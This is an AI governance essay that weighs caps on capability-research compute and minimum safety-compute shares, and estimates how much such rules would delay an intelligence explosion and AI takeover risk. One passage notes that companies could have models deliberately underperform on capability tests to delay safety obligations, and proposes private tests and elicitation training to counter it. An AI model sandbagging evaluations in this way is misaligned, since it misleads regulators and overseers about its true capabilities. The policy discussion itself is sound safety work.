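Dean and Larsen would limit capability research directly. In their example, it falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, while other research, which they equate with safety research, rises from 4 to 11 percent. The change frees 46 percentage points of compute, counting customer use that feeds back into training. Customers get 32 of those points, and other research and safeguard classifiers get 7 each.

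Safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 37 percent, about a sixfold increase, although safety research gets only 2.75 times as many chips. If customers had received all the freed compute, the share would still have risen to 17 percent with no extra chips for safety. A target stated as a share of research compute therefore also needs a minimum amount of safety compute.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research. The 15 percent cap is stricter than the 19 percent in their example.

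Gan's model gives a somewhat shorter delay. It assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so the number of months to completion, T, satisfies

2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + 1.83 ÷ √(new research share ÷ old research share)

If the share doesn't change, T is 18 months. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent raises T to 27 months, a delay of nine months. The estimates aren't fully comparable, because Gan starts counting only when AI can automate software engineering.

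Neither delay would be enough by itself. Dean and Larsen say that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to set up a more durable policy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require international coordination.

Another way to slow AI research, besides capping compute, is to make companies use older models for it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), judge caps to be about as good or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed.

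### Whether the share should rise with capability

Most of the extra time gained from a constant limit on research compute comes while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof) similarly argues for adjustable limits on research compute instead of pauses. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that safety get 25 percent of compute by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. The index is a combined measure of capability, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

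An index score works better as a trigger than as a measure of growth, because a trigger only requires knowing whether models have passed a certain point. But a company could delay the obligation by making its models underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project suggests keeping some of the tests private, and training models on the tested tasks to reveal hidden ability.

Gan's best rules do the opposite, starting with a large safety share and reducing it, because safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger and customers' compute becomes more valuable as models improve. The disagreement is largely about how much better safety research becomes when it can study and use stronger models. In Gan's model, safety's share can rise relative to customers' only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the period. Gan assumes a tenfold improvement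 for capability research and none for safety research, which favors a large early share for safety.

A rising share also has a practical advantage, since a company that starts small has time to find projects and hire people.

### Objections to fixed shares

The most obvious way to defeat a target is to relabel existing projects as safety work. A company that gives safety 4 percent of its compute and has to reach 25 percent could make up much of the difference this way. To prevent this, Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful work as capability research. The AI Futures Project would instead make companies publish the code and results of everything they count toward the minimum. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

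If researchers have to publish their work, they might avoid testing a company's real production code, because they would have to reveal it. Their results would then be less relevant to the models people use. The AI Futures Project would let outside auditors approve exceptions to publication. It would also start the minimum at about 5 percent, which is low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities work.

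Genuine safety research can also speed up capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25 percent of compute on safety would help capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent directly on them. If 70 percent were reserved for customers, only 5 percent would be left for capability research, so this benefit would double the effective compute for capabilities.

Diminishing returns are another problem. By Gan's formula, raising safety's share from 5 to 25 percent increases the rate of learning by only 62 percent:

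½ + ½ × √(25 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.62

This weakens the case for very large shares, but a modest gain in knowledge can still be worth a lot. At 14.8 percent, learning is only 36 percent faster than at 5 percent, yet H falls by 38 percent. The square root is an assumption, and real returns could be better or worse.

A company may also lack good safety projects, or researchers to run them. Suppose its total compute grows fourfold in a year while safety's share rises from 4 to 25 percent. Its safety researchers would have 25 times as much compute, and without many new colleagues they might use it on experiments that teach them little. The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies donate compute to outside safety nonprofits, which helps if those groups have ideas they lack the compute to test.

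A spending target can reward wasteful checks. A company might meet a 10 percent target by spending 6 percent of its resources on safety research and 4 percent on monitoring. If better monitors then do the same job with 0.2 percent, the company's safety share falls to 6.2 percent, and it misses the target because it became more efficient. Excluding monitoring from the target fixes this case, but the same problem would arise if a researcher designed a safety experiment that needs fewer resources.

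The alternative is to set a target for results, such as a minimum detection rate for monitors or a maximum level of risk. The AI Futures Project prefers a risk limit in principle and gives 1 percent a month as an example. But it concedes that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. A compute share measures safety more crudely, but auditors can check it more easily.

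A regulator can set a fixed share before knowing how well safety research works, which is an advantage. Gan tested 13 possibilities and found that, at the baseline cost to customers, a fixed share chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best informed choice when safety work didn't advance capability. When it did advance capability, the fixed share fell short by up to 5.9 points, so the overlap between safety and capability research matters more here than uncertainty about how productive safety research is.

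A company that moves compute away from capability research may also lose ground to rivals. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which one company's credible commitment to safety leads its competitors to slow down too. Rivals have to believe the commitment, which is a reason for Lifland's audited disclosures. On competition between countries, Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has a large enough lead over China to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI compute.

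A slowdown could also make later AI progress much faster if compute keeps growing and the slowdown then collapses, as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns. It cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes the intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, the fourfold growth in compute during a one-year delay would make it about 2.6 times as fast. This is an argument against relying on a temporary cap on capability research, but it doesn't apply to safety compute taken from customers, which leaves the pace of capability research unchanged.
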